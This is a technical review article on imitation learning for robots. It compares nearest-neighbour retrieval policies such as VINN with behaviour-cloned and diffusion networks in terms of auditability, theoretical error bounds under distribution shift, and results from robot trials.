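# Nearest-neighbour and neural policies in imitation learning: how far each can be audited and how each behaves in unfamiliar conditions

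## How retrieval policies and neural policies choose an action

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a robot or simulated agent learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of observations, usually camera images, paired with the actions the expert took. An engineer uses the demonstrations to build a policy, the rule that maps the robot's current observation to its next action. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. In *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy*, Arunachalam, Silwal and colleagues (2022) taught a four-fingered robot hand to flip and rotate objects. They used trial and error only in simulation because it would have taken days on the real hand and might have damaged it.

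A parametric policy is a neural network trained on demonstrations, and the robot needs only the network's weights when it runs. With a retrieval policy, the robot keeps the demonstrations, searches them at every step for moments that resemble the present one, and reuses the actions recorded there.

The choice between a retrieval policy and a neural policy affects whether a person can check why the robot moved as it did, and whether anyone can predict what it will do in a situation unlike the recordings. Retrieval is attractive for checking because every action comes with a list of the recorded moments behind it. How useful that list is depends on how the policy computes the action.

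### Behaviour cloning

The standard way to train a parametric policy is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Mani, Chandra and colleagues (2024), in *DiffClone*, write the objective as

min over π of Σ L(π(s), a),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of a situation s and an expert action a, π(s) is the action the policy predicts, and L is a penalty for the difference, commonly its square. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions sit close to the expert's actions on average. At run time an image goes in and an action comes out. Every demonstration has had some influence on every weight, so no particular recording stands behind a particular action.

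### Looking up an action

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues, 2021) introduced VINN (Visual Imitation through Nearest Neighbours), the best-known retrieval policy for camera images. Before the robot acts, VINN passes every frame of every demonstration through an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It stores each embedding with the action the expert took at that frame.

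When the robot runs, it encodes the current camera image in the same way. It then measures the straight-line distance from the new embedding to each stored one and keeps the k nearest frames. With k = 1 it copies the single nearest action. With a larger k it takes a kernel-weighted average, in which nearer frames count for more. If dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, that neighbour's weight is

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ),

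and the action is the sum of the neighbours' actions, each multiplied by its weight. The weights always add up to one.

If k, the number of neighbours, is too small, the action may jump from one step to the next, but if it is too large, unrelated frames start to influence the action. Pari and colleagues saw no significant improvement beyond k = 20. Their search took about 0.038 seconds per step, roughly half the time needed to encode the image.

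For example, a robot might have only three frames in memory, A, B and C. Its stored actions are sideways moves in centimetres, positive to the right.

| Frame | Distance | exp(−distance) | Weight | Stored move | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.48 | +2 | +0.96 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.32 | +1 | +0.32 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.20 | −3 | −0.59 |

The contributions add up to about +0.70 cm. Copying the nearest frame would have given +2 cm, and a plain average of the three would have given zero. The expert never made a 0.70 cm move, but the contributions show where it came from. Frame C, the least similar of the three, reduces the total by more than half a centimetre. Deleting C raises the total to about +1.60 cm. A behaviour-cloned network can't be edited as directly, because removing a demonstration means retraining it.

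Small changes to the formula can also affect how much each neighbour counts. VINN's rule has the plain distance in the exponent, but Mani and colleagues restate it with the squared distance. In the three-frame case, this changes the action only from 0.70 to 0.77 cm. For neighbours at distances 2 and 3, however, it reduces the weight of the farther one relative to the nearer from about 0.37 to under 0.01. An auditor therefore has to read the code as well as the paper.

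Pari and colleagues multiplied the average by factors below one before the robot carried it out, partly because the stored actions were estimates. Their demonstrators held a reacher-grabber with a camera on it, and software reconstructed the movement from the video.

### From juggling robots to trained encoders

Nearest-neighbour lookup is much older than deep learning. Atkeson, in *Using Local Models to Control Movement* (1989), traces its network form to designs by Steinbuch and Taylor in the early 1960s. In *Learning to Catch*, Aha and Salzberg (1994) tried several variants on a simulated robot that had to catch a flying ball. An agent that already knew the right moves corrected the robot when it erred. Methods that fit a regression to the neighbours are usually stronger, but they had trouble on this task, and Aha and Salzberg suspected that its non-linearities were the cause.

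*Locally Weighted Learning* (Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, 1997), one of two surveys of the field published that year, distinguishes copying the nearest point, averaging nearby points, and locally weighted regression, which fits a line or surface to the neighbours and reads the answer off it. Robot papers, including VINN's, often call averaging locally weighted regression. Averaging is the special case in which the fitted surface is horizontal. An average always stays within the range of the neighbours' actions, but a sloping line can go beyond it, so the two methods may give different actions where data are sparse.

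The companion survey, *Locally Weighted Learning for Control* (1997) by the same three researchers, describes a robot that learned devil sticking, a form of juggling in which two hand sticks bat a third back and forth. Its best run exceeded 2,000 consecutive hits. Most of the systems in the survey modelled the task from the robot's own stored experience rather than imitating a teacher. But they used the same retrieval methods as nearest-neighbour imitation, including a distance threshold beyond which the robot should stop relying on stored experience and use another method. Mansimov and Cho returned to the approach in 2018 with *Simple Nearest Neighbor Policy Method for Continuous Control Tasks*, which Pari and colleagues cite among the earlier successes of nearest-neighbour control.

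These older systems had no way to compare images. People chose the five state variables and five action variables that described each of the devil-sticking robot's throws, and the 1997 control survey lists dependence on a good prior choice of representation among the method's drawbacks. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2016) faced the same difficulty in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation*, where they used nearest-neighbour lookup to choose which of several trained controllers should handle a rod, based on its starting orientation. The method succeeded in 90.8% of trials, but someone had to specify orientation as the variable to match, and on a physical robot the method would have needed motion-capture markers to measure it.

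A trained encoder removes that manual step. VINN's encoder started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pari and colleagues then tuned it on frames from their own demonstrations, without using the actions, by training it to give matching outputs for differently cropped, recoloured or blurred versions of the same image. On held-out door-opening recordings, the mean squared error of the predicted actions was 0.092 with both stages, 0.098 without the tuning and 0.152 without the ImageNet start. On the real robot, leaving out the tuning did far more harm than the small offline difference would suggest.

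So most modern retrieval policies do most of their computation in a neural network, and only the step from embedding to action is nonparametric. The encoder determines both which frames are nearest to the current image and the scale of the distances. In the example, doubling all three distances changes the action from 0.70 to about 1.21 cm, even though the recordings and the order of the neighbours stay the same. A list of retrieved frames does not show why the encoder placed them close to the current image.

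Retrieval does not always require an image encoder. One version of the policy in Arunachalam and colleagues matched on 15 measured numbers, the positions of four fingertips and the object, so a person can recompute each distance from quantities with a physical meaning. The image version used embeddings of 2,048 numbers.

### From replay to diffusion

A range of designs falls between pure lookup and a pure network. The rows below are ordered from policies that rely most on stored recordings at run time to those that keep none.

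| Policy | What it keeps for use | How it arrives at an action |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Whole demonstrations | Picks one, brings the arm into line with the object, repeats the recorded motion |
| Nearest frame | Embeddings and actions of all frames | Copies the action of the closest frame |
| Kernel-weighted average | The same | Averages the actions of the k closest frames |
| Hybrid | Demonstrations and trained weights | A network adjusts or combines what retrieval returns |
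| Regression network | Trained weights | Computes one action directly from the image |
| Diffusion policy | Trained weights | Starts from random noise and refines it into an action sequence |

*On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation* (2023) classifies methods by whether they retrieve and whether they split a task into an alignment phase and an interaction phase. VINN retrieves but does not split the task, and plain behaviour cloning does neither. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) is a recent example of a hybrid.

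Among regression networks, "behaviour cloning on representations" allows the cleanest comparison with retrieval. The engineer freezes the same encoder that the retrieval policy uses and trains only a few final layers to output the action, so the encoder cannot be the cause of any difference in behaviour. Comparing VINN with a network trained end to end changes both the encoder and the action rule, so either could be the cause.

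Averaging assumes that a weighted average of valid actions is also valid, as Pari and colleagues state. This is often true, but it fails when an object stands in the way and the expert sometimes went round it on the left and sometimes on the right, because the average goes straight ahead into the object. Regression networks trained on squared error have the same problem, since the single output that minimises squared error is the mean. If such a network were trained on the actions +2, +1 and −3 for three indistinguishable images, its best output would be zero.

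A diffusion policy can choose one of several possible actions instead of averaging them. In the version that Mani and colleagues built, an encoder processes the image and the system appends the arm's current joint angles. During training, the program takes the next several actions from a demonstration, adds random noise of varying strength, and trains a network to predict the noise from the noisy sequence and the observation. At run time, it starts with pure noise, subtracts the network's estimate, and repeats until an action sequence remains. Different starting noise can lead to different sequences for the same image, such as going left or going right, so one run does not show everything the policy might do in that situation. Although a diffusion policy stores no demonstrations, its output can in principle still come very close to one of them.

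### Two sources of unfamiliar situations

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the robot meets in use. It has two sources, which require different remedies.

One source of unfamiliar situations is the policy itself. Supervised learning normally assumes that new examples resemble the training examples, but a robot's actions determine what it observes next. If the right move in the three-frame example was +2 cm and the arm moved only 0.70 cm, it is now 1.3 cm short of where the expert was, and the next image may not match any recording well. The policy can then choose a worse action, which leads to an even less familiar image. Ross and Bagnell analysed this compounding error in 2010. A year later, they and Gordon proposed DAgger, which addresses it by having an expert label the situations that the learner actually reaches. Arunachalam and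 colleagues point out that such an expert is not always available.

Retrieval policies make wrong moves too. Pari and colleagues argue that VINN can recover from moderate deviations because the stored door-opening actions tend to re-centre the robot. That is plausible, but the recovery would depend as much on those recordings as on lookup. If the expert never strayed and never corrected course, the policy has no corrections to retrieve.

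Unfamiliar observations can also come from changes in the environment, such as a new object, a different position, other lighting or a covered door handle. The arm may be exactly where the expert's was, but the embedding will still be different. Some changes, such as a repainted wall, should not affect the correct action, and the policy fails only if its encoder reacts to the paint. Moving the object is harder to handle because the correct action changes too, and the memory may contain nothing suitable. Changing a written instruction is an extreme case, since the required action can change while the image stays identical. A policy that retrieves on images alone would return the same neighbours as before.

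In a real trial, changes in the scene and the policy's own errors both affect the result. If a covered handle causes a bad first lookup, the resulting move takes the arm off course, and the success rate counts the failure without separating the two causes. Testing a policy on held-out recordings removes the effect of its own earlier errors, because the policy predicts actions but never carries them out. Pari and colleagues ran both kinds of test and concluded that low error on recordings seemed necessary for success on the robot but was not sufficient. They suspected that the gap came from situations off the demonstrated path, where a policy has to correct its earlier mistakes.

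## What can be proved about actions far from the demonstrations

A retrieval policy computes its action from a short formula, so its behaviour on unfamiliar input can be worked out on paper. Neural networks are harder to analyse, and most theorems about them cover idealised versions. For both, a single action is easier to analyse than a whole task, where errors compound.

### The range of possible actions

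A policy that copies the nearest frame always returns a stored action. A policy that takes a kernel-weighted average, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, returns an action in the convex hull of the stored actions, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For sideways movement alone, the hull is the interval between the smallest and largest stored moves. If no demonstration contains a sideways move of more than 3 cm, no camera image can make either policy command one.

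This guarantee holds whatever the camera sees, even if the lens is covered. But it limits only individual steps, so an arm can still travel a metre by repeating a 2 cm move fifty times. The hull also contains actions that no expert took, such as the average of going left and going right round an obstacle.

A local linear fit can produce actions far outside the convex hull of the demonstrated actions. If the demonstrations contain a move of +1 cm at position 0 and +2 cm at position 1, the line through them gives +6 cm at position 5.

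Engineers can also limit a neural policy by clipping its output. Clipping usually restricts each number in the action separately, whereas averaging demonstrated actions also restricts how the numbers combine. If the demonstrator always stopped the arm before closing the gripper, clipping would still allow full speed and full grip together, but averaging would not.

### Why the action carries no sign of novelty

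In the three-frame example, the distances were 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and the action was +0.70 cm. If a far stranger camera image makes every distance larger by 10, each term exp(−dᵢ) and the sum that divides it shrink by the same factor, exp(−10). The factor cancels, so the weights stay the same and the robot again moves +0.70 cm. Neither the weights nor the action reveals that the image is unfamiliar, so a warning has to be based on the distances.

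Squaring the distances in the exponent raises the action from +0.77 to +2.00 cm. The distances 10.1, 10.5 and 11.0 have squares of about 102, 110 and 121, so frame A receives more than 99.9% of the weight.

The general pattern follows from moving the query far out in one direction. Let u be a direction of length one, t the distance travelled along it, and xᵢ the embedding of frame i. For large t, the distance from the query to frame i is approximately t − u·xᵢ, where u·xᵢ measures how far the frame itself lies in direction u. The common t cancels from the exp(−d) weights, which tend to

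exp(u·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·xⱼ).

As the query moves away from the demonstrations in a fixed direction u, the action settles at a constant that depends on u. If the weights use squared distance, the squared distance from a query at tu to frame xᵢ is t² − 2t(u·xᵢ) + ‖xᵢ‖². The t² is the same for every frame and cancels, but the middle term keeps growing with t, so the frame furthest in direction u eventually takes all the weight. The policy then copies that frame's action with no visible sign of uncertainty.

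### How wrong a copied action can be

A bound on the error needs an assumption about the expert. Suppose the expert's action changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two situations, a condition called Lipschitz continuity. Write π*(x) for the expert's action in situation x. If the nearest stored frame is xᵢ, at distance d, the policy copies π*(xᵢ) and its error is

|π*(x) − π*(xᵢ)| ≤ L·d.

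Applying the same step to each neighbour shows that the error of an averaged action is at most L times the weighted mean distance to the neighbours. In the three-frame example, the bound is 0.1L for copying and about 0.41L for averaging. Copying has the better worst case if the recordings are exact, but averaging helps when the stored actions contain random errors, as VINN's estimated actions did.

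Nobody knows L, but the recordings give a lower bound. Frames A and C are at most 1.1 apart by the triangle inequality, and their actions differ by 5 cm, so L is at least about 4.5 cm per unit. The guarantee for copying frame A is therefore no better than 0.45 cm. No finite set of recordings can rule out a larger L, because the expert's action could be changing faster somewhere between the recorded frames.

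In some common situations no finite L exists. A fingertip just above a table should keep descending, and a fingertip touching it should stop, although the two positions are almost identical. The same problem arises with the obstacle that the expert passes on either side, because the demonstrations then pair identical observations with opposite actions. Copying the action from one frame gives a valid move here, though the policy may switch sides at the next step. The encoder can also create the problem by giving nearly the same embedding to two images that require different actions.

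### What coverage costs

If L is finite, shorter distances to the nearest frame mean smaller possible errors, but the number of frames needed to shorten those distances depends on how many quantities can vary. The position of an object that slides on a table has two coordinates. If each is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs about 10 × 10 = 100 frames. An object held freely in space has three coordinates of position and three of orientation, so the same spacing needs about 10⁶, or one million, frames. Recording them at ten useful frames per second, with no repetition, would take almost 28 hours.

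This comparison understates how many points are needed in six dimensions, because the same grid spacing leaves larger gaps there. The centre of a grid cell is about 0.07 from the nearest grid point in two dimensions but 0.12 in six, and reducing that distance to 0.07 takes about 27 million points. For the 15 measured numbers that Arunachalam and colleagues used for their robot hand, a full grid at spacing 0.1 would need 10¹⁵ points.

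Real tasks need far fewer recordings than covering the whole space would, because an expert visits only a small part of it. The number needed then depends on how many quantities vary independently within that part, which may be much smaller than the number of entries in an embedding. But that many recordings are no longer enough if the robot leaves the part the expert visited.

A grid treats every situation as equally important. Statisticians study a less demanding case called covariate shift, in which some situations become more or less common between training and use while the correct answer in each stays the same. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) analyses this case for classification. Its transfer exponent describes how the ratio of training probability to test probability in a small ball around a test situation changes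 as the ball shrinks. Depending on the exponent, labelled examples from the new setting may add little or improve the classifier greatly.

Suppose 990 of a robot's 1,000 demonstration frames show a cup on the left of a table and 10 show it on the right. If the cup is always on the right when the robot is deployed, the policy has about ten relevant frames. If no demonstration shows the cup on the right, more recordings of the same kind won't help.

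Pathak, Ma and Wainwright extended the idea to regression, the setting that matches continuous robot actions. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022), they replaced the transfer exponent with a finer measure of similarity and applied it to a class of functions that includes the limited-slope rules assumed above. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (2023) covers training data that arrive in sequence, like the frames of a demonstration. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one recording hold much less information than a thousand independent ones.

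Even if the expert's actions vary smoothly with the situation, the demonstrations still need to overlap with the new situations. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves this for estimates of an average outcome over the new situations, showing that no number of bounded derivatives makes up for poor overlap between the training and test distributions.

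The theory also gives reason to doubt the fixed number of neighbours, k, that retrieval policies usually use. With k = 20, the twentieth neighbour may be close in a well-recorded region and very far away in a sparse one. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that choosing k separately for each query outperforms a fixed k. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that a nearest-neighbour method that adapts to how the training points are spread reaches the best possible convergence rate, up to logarithmic factors. These results concern average error as the data grow, so they don't bound the error of any single action.

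### How networks continue beyond their data

The best-known result for neural networks concerns those built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the output of such a network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. Far from the origin, a further step of size h in direction v changes the output by approximately β·h, where β is a constant that depends on v and the training data. The proof covers two-layer networks of infinite width, trained with squared error and infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

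Extrapolating in a straight line can be right or badly wrong. Suppose an expert always moves a gripper half of the remaining distance to a cup, and the demonstrations cover cups up to 10 cm away on either side. If the cup is 30 cm to the right, the expert would move 15 cm. An ideal ReLU network would do the same, since Xu and colleagues also proved that these networks can learn a linear rule everywhere if the training data cover every direction. Nearest-frame retrieval would copy the 5 cm move recorded at 10 cm. Four such moves bring the gripper back within the demonstrated range, so retrieval succeeds in this case, but slowly.

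If every demonstration had the cup at the gripper or to its right, a robot using retrieval would stand still when the cup was on the left. The nearest frame would be the one with the gripper already at the cup, where the action is zero. The network's guarantee would not hold either, because no training data would determine its slope to the left. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, and their errors on linear functions grew when the training data left out some directions.

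Other activation functions extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues obtained good results when the activation resembled the function to be learned, but an engineer rarely knows that function in advance. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports measurements of a GELU network that diverged on both sides. One might have expected it to level off on one side, because a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, is almost linear on one side and almost zero on the other.

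Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, can prevent unbounded output. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) showed that infinitely wide, fully connected networks without it give unbounded predictions for some training sets. With one such operation anywhere in the network, the expected prediction stays bounded across all inputs. In their small experiments, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation levelled off.

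The theorem gives the limit as n·√(C·max|y|/λ_min), where n is the number of training examples, max|y| is the largest training target, and C and λ_min depend on the network and the data. The printed formula cannot be right, because doubling every target in the infinite-width model doubles the prediction but raises the printed limit by only about 41%. Repeating the proof with the usual norms gives n·C·max|y|/λ_min, which is still finite but may be enormous. This limit also applies to the average over random starting weights, whereas a robot runs one trained network. The convex hull of the stored actions is a much tighter limit.

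Camera images differ because pixel values have a maximum, and an unfamiliar image need not lie far out along any line. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, the predictions moved towards one constant, close to the best single answer possible without using the input. The researchers' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in the later layers, which leaves the network's fixed bias terms to determine the output. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

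If a behaviour-cloned robot follows the same pattern, the constant for squared error is the mean action in the demonstrations. In the three-frame example the mean is zero, so the robot would stop. In a task where every recorded action pushes forward, it would keep pushing. Kang and colleagues used the effect to make a classifier abstain by default, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They did not test robot policies, and the average action in a demonstration set is rarely safe everywhere.

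The finding also matters for retrieval, because the encoder is a network. If an unfamiliar image produces an embedding with unusually small values, the embedding lies near the origin. The nearest frames are then those with small embeddings, and the distances to them may be no larger than usual. It is unknown whether VINN's encoder does this, because Kang and colleagues trained their networks on labelled tasks and VINN's encoder was tuned without labels.

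### Small errors over a long task

A bound on one action does not bound the outcome of a task. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 analysis starts with a policy that chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step along the expert's path. In the worst case, the first mistake ruins every remaining step. For a task of H steps, the expected number of ruined steps is then at most

ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2,

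which grows with the square of the task length. With ε = 0.001, the limit is about 5 steps for a task of 100 steps and about 500 for a task of 1,000.

In this argument, an action is either right or wrong, which works for chess moves. But a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so a prediction almost never matches the expert's action exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average error shrinks to 1/n with n samples while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. The probability of a mismatch, ε, is then one, and the quadratic bound does not rule out failure at every step.

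They went on to prove that the continuous case can be much worse. Their main theorem concerns systems that are stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the learner sees only demonstrations. For any method that produces a similarly smooth policy, some such system exists in which the error during execution is at least a constant times

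min{1.05^H·ε_n, 1/(ML²)}.

Here ε_n is the error achievable on the expert's own situations with n demonstrations, and L and M limit the slope and curvature of the learned policy. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 when H is 100 steps and 17,000 when H is 200, but the second term caps the total.

Nearest-frame retrieval falls outside the theorem because its action jumps whenever a different frame becomes nearest. An average over all frames with squared distances is smooth, so the theorem does apply to it, with a cap that depends on how steep and curved the average is. Escaping the theorem does not make copying safe, though, as the two-dimensional system at the core of the proof shows. With one parameter set to 0.2, it becomes

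s′ = 1.2s + 0.3y + u and y′ = −0.3s + 0.6y,

where s is a sideways deviation, y is a second coordinate, u is the robot's action and the prime marks the next step. (A second action exists, but it is zero in all the demonstrations.) Every demonstration has s = 0, and the expert chooses u = −0.3y, which keeps s at zero.

Suppose a small error has put the robot at s = 0.01 and the memory holds frames densely along y. The nearest frame has the same y and s = 0, so the policy copies u = −0.3y. The deviation then follows s′ = 1.2s and is 38 times larger after 20 steps. If the robot had done nothing, the deviation would eventually have decayed toward zero. In the proof's other system, where −0.95 replaces 1.2 and y no longer depends on s, the same copied actions make the deviation shrink. The two systems produce identical demonstrations, so the memory cannot be used to tell which one the robot is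 in.

The limited range of retrieved actions eventually limits the deviation. If the demonstrations cover y from −1 to 1, the copied action cannot exceed 0.3 in size, and the deviation levels off at 12 because the system itself is stable, though this is still 1,200 times the initial error. The deviation would also be bounded for a network with clipped outputs, for the same reason.

Simchowitz and colleagues describe a non-smooth policy that avoids the exponential growth in a one-dimensional version of the problem. It switches between opposite corrections as the deviation passes through a series of nested intervals. A designer has to build in that switching, whereas the locations of a nearest-frame policy's jumps depend on the recordings.

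Another theorem applies to systems that are unstable without control. It shows that, in sufficiently many dimensions, the worst-case error of any policy that learns from demonstrations alone, including retrieval, can double at every step until it reaches a constant level. This can happen in balancing tasks, but may never happen with an arm moving slowly through free space.

Better data can prevent the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H if the expert corrects disturbances and the demonstrated situations spread widely enough around the intended path. The proof requires a smooth learned policy, so it does not cover nearest-frame copying. In the two-dimensional example, however, retrieval would also have had a useful action to copy if the recordings had included s = 0.01 and the expert's correction.

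In their simulations of a system built for the main theorem, a behaviour-cloned network's error on held-out data fell during training while its error in execution rose, so an offline test can mislead. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies over long runs because the system was stable without control. A diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and executing sequences of four or eight actions at a time improved it further. The researchers attribute the gain from sequences to the system staying stable while each one runs without feedback. A policy that retrieves whole sequences should benefit in the same way.

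### A network tied to stored memories

Some hybrids attempt to combine retrieval's limits with a network's flexibility. Difference-aware retrieval, the 2026 hybrid, comes with a theorem about smoothing. The one with an explicit bound on task performance is the memory-consistent neural network, which Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, built from a nearest-neighbour lookup and a trained network. It keeps a selection of demonstrated situations, called memories, and computes

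f(x) = e^(−λd)·a + L·(1 − e^(−λd))·σ(g(x)).

In this formula, a is the stored action of the nearest memory, d is the distance to that memory, and g(x) is the network's output, which σ squeezes into the range from −1 to 1. L is the largest allowed action, not a slope, and λ sets how quickly control passes from the memory to the network.

At a memory, the distance d is zero and the policy repeats the stored action exactly. With the researchers' settings of L = 1 and λ = 0.1, the memory has 90% of the weight at distance 1 and 37% at distance 10. Far from all memories, where an auditor would most want a constraint, the network determines the action almost alone. The only remaining limit is that the action lies between −1 and 1, which is true of any network whose output is restricted to that range.

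The bound compares the total reward of the expert, J(π*), with that of the learned policy, J(π̂):

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min{H, H²·|A|·L·(1 − e^(−λd))}.

H is again the number of steps and |A| the number of possible actions, but d is now the distance from the most isolated possible state to its nearest memory. The proof combines the quadratic compounding argument with the fact that all networks of this form, whatever their weights, must agree closely near the memories.

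The proof depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the expert's own policy has the form of the equation for f(x), for some choice of network weights. The second is that there are finitely many possible actions, although the experiments use continuous ones.

The first term, H, carries no information if each step is worth at most one unit of reward, because no policy can then lose more than H. The second term matters only when it is below H. With H = 100 and |A| = L = 1, this requires 1 − e^(−λd) < 0.01, so λd must be below about 0.01. At λ = 0.1, every possible situation would have to lie within about 0.1 of a memory. A realistic limit would be stricter, because |A| = 1 means the robot has only one possible action and cannot choose wrongly. With two actions, the permitted distance halves to about 0.05.

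The benchmark is much further from meeting this condition. Its human datasets for a simulated robot hand contain 25 demonstrations and 5,000 recorded steps per task, or 200 steps per demonstration. The policy keeps 10% of the steps, about 500 memories. With H = 200, those memories would have to come within 0.05 of every possible state of a hand with more than twenty controlled joints, which the coverage calculation shows is impossible.

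Another weakness appears when λ is zero. The formula then reduces to copying the nearest memory, and the bound becomes zero, which would mean a perfect policy. The bound becomes zero because the first assumption now requires the expert to be a nearest-neighbour policy too. The bound also holds for any network weights, trained or untrained, so it cannot be used to explain what training adds.

The benchmark results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 is expert level. VINN used raw measurements for the hand tasks and image embeddings for driving.

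| Task and demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Nearest frame | VINN | Memory-consistent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen, 25 human | 58.7 | 63.3 | 46.8 | 107.0 |
| Hammer a nail, 25 human | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Open a door, 25 human | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Hammer a nail, 5,000 from a trained policy | 107.0 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 124.7 |
| Move a ball to a target, 5,000 from a trained policy | 103.0 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 107.8 |
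| Drive in lane, 400 from a hand-coded expert | 35.0 | 34.0 | 29.1 | 43.1 |

The gain on the pen task is large. On the hammer task with human demonstrations, Sridhar and colleagues describe an order-of-magnitude improvement, from a reward of −11 to 262, but both policies score under 5 on the common scale and essentially fail. Pure retrieval needs broad coverage, and on the ball task even a million recorded steps were not enough. Copying the nearest step reached only a quarter of expert level. The target moves at random in every run, so a frame with a similar hand position may have the wrong destination.

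An appendix includes a second driving task, set in a town. The memory-consistent network scored −15.5 on it, compared with −15.0 for the researchers' own behaviour cloning and −7.9 for VINN. These differences are within the spread between runs, but they do not support the main text's claim that adding memories improved performance on every task.

The theorem also suggests that more memories should help, because each one can only reduce the distance to the most isolated state. In the experiments, however, performance peaked when the policy kept 10–20% of the data, then fell towards that of nearest-frame copying as the share approached 100%. Memories chosen to spread across the data worked considerably better than the same number picked at random.

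## Robot trials in scenes that differ from the demonstrations

In a robot trial, researchers change the scene, run the policy and count successes, so they need no assumption about how smoothly the expert acts. Trials usually include few runs because someone has to reset the scene after each one.

### A cabinet with a covered handle

The door-opening study by Pari and colleagues was the first to compare VINN with behaviour cloning on representations, a network that adds three trained layers to the same encoder. Three people recorded 71 door openings in their kitchens. A mobile robot then had to grip the handle of a loaded cabinet and pull the door open, starting about 15 cm away with a random sideways offset of up to 5 cm.

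The first test used the three cabinets from the demonstrations, unchanged. VINN opened the door in 24 of 30 rollouts (80%) and the network in 16 (53.3%). A gap of that size would appear in about one experiment in twenty if the two policies were equally good. Another network, trained end to end, never gripped the handle. Retrieval with an encoder trained only on ImageNet gripped it in 6 rollouts and opened no doors. That policy had the same stored actions as VINN, so its failure came from the encoder.

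One flaw in the comparison is that the researchers tuned the retrieval policies' rule for closing the gripper separately for each experiment, while the network relied on a trained classifier. The network never gripped the handle in 13 of its 14 failures, so better gripper tuning might have prevented some of them.

For the second test, Pari and colleagues covered parts of one of the three cabinets and ran each policy ten times per condition.

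| Parts covered | VINN | Network with the same encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| Signs and handle | 70% | 10% |
| Signs, handle and one bin | 50% | 0% |
| Signs, handle and both bins | 0% | 0% |

Ten rollouts give only a rough success rate. For 7 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89%. The gaps in the two middle rows are still hard to attribute to chance (p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03 on Fisher's exact test). The paper's headline figures for novel scenes, 40% against 3.3%, average the three covered conditions. The door in these trials was in the demonstrations, although Pari and colleagues also write of novel doors.

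When both bins were covered, neither policy opened the door. The encoder failed, which Pari and colleagues expected because no large visual markers remained. When only the signs and handle were covered, the embeddings still held enough information for VINN to succeed seven times, so the network's drop to one success must come from the layers that turn an embedding into a move.

It is less clear why VINN coped better, since Pari and colleagues did not test their re-centring explanation. A direct test would start both policies off the demonstrated path, in front of an uncovered cabinet, and record whether their next few moves lead back to the path.

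Another possible explanation is that door-opening moves are rather alike. VINN can only mix recorded moves, so even badly chosen neighbours may give a usable one, while the network's output has no such restriction. One baseline in the study ignored the camera and predicted the average recorded move for each time step. Its error on held-out recordings was 0.227, compared with 0.634 for random moves and 0.092 for VINN, so much of the motion is predictable without camera images. The similarity between moves can't be the whole explanation, though, because VINN opened no doors once both bins were covered. Running the camera-free policy on the robot would have shown how much the lookup added.

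### Robot hands and unfamiliar objects

In their study of a four-fingered hand, Arunachalam and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of each of three tasks and ran every policy ten times per task. They did not test new objects, so unfamiliar situations arose mainly from the policies' own errors.

| Task | Retrieval on measured positions | Retrieval on images | Cloned networks |
|---|---|---|---|
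| Flip a block | 80% | 90% | 0% |
| Spin a knob | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotate a cube by 90° | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Rotate a cube by 180° | 80% | 50% | 0% |

In the knob task, retrieval on images never succeeded. The demonstrations did contain suitable actions, because retrieval on measured positions succeeded in six of ten trials. Arunachalam and colleagues blame the encoder, which had few images of a cluttered scene to learn from. The measurements support this explanation. They did not include the knob's rotation, and the knob stayed in one place, so only the fingertip positions varied, and an encoder that captured only the fingers would have been enough.

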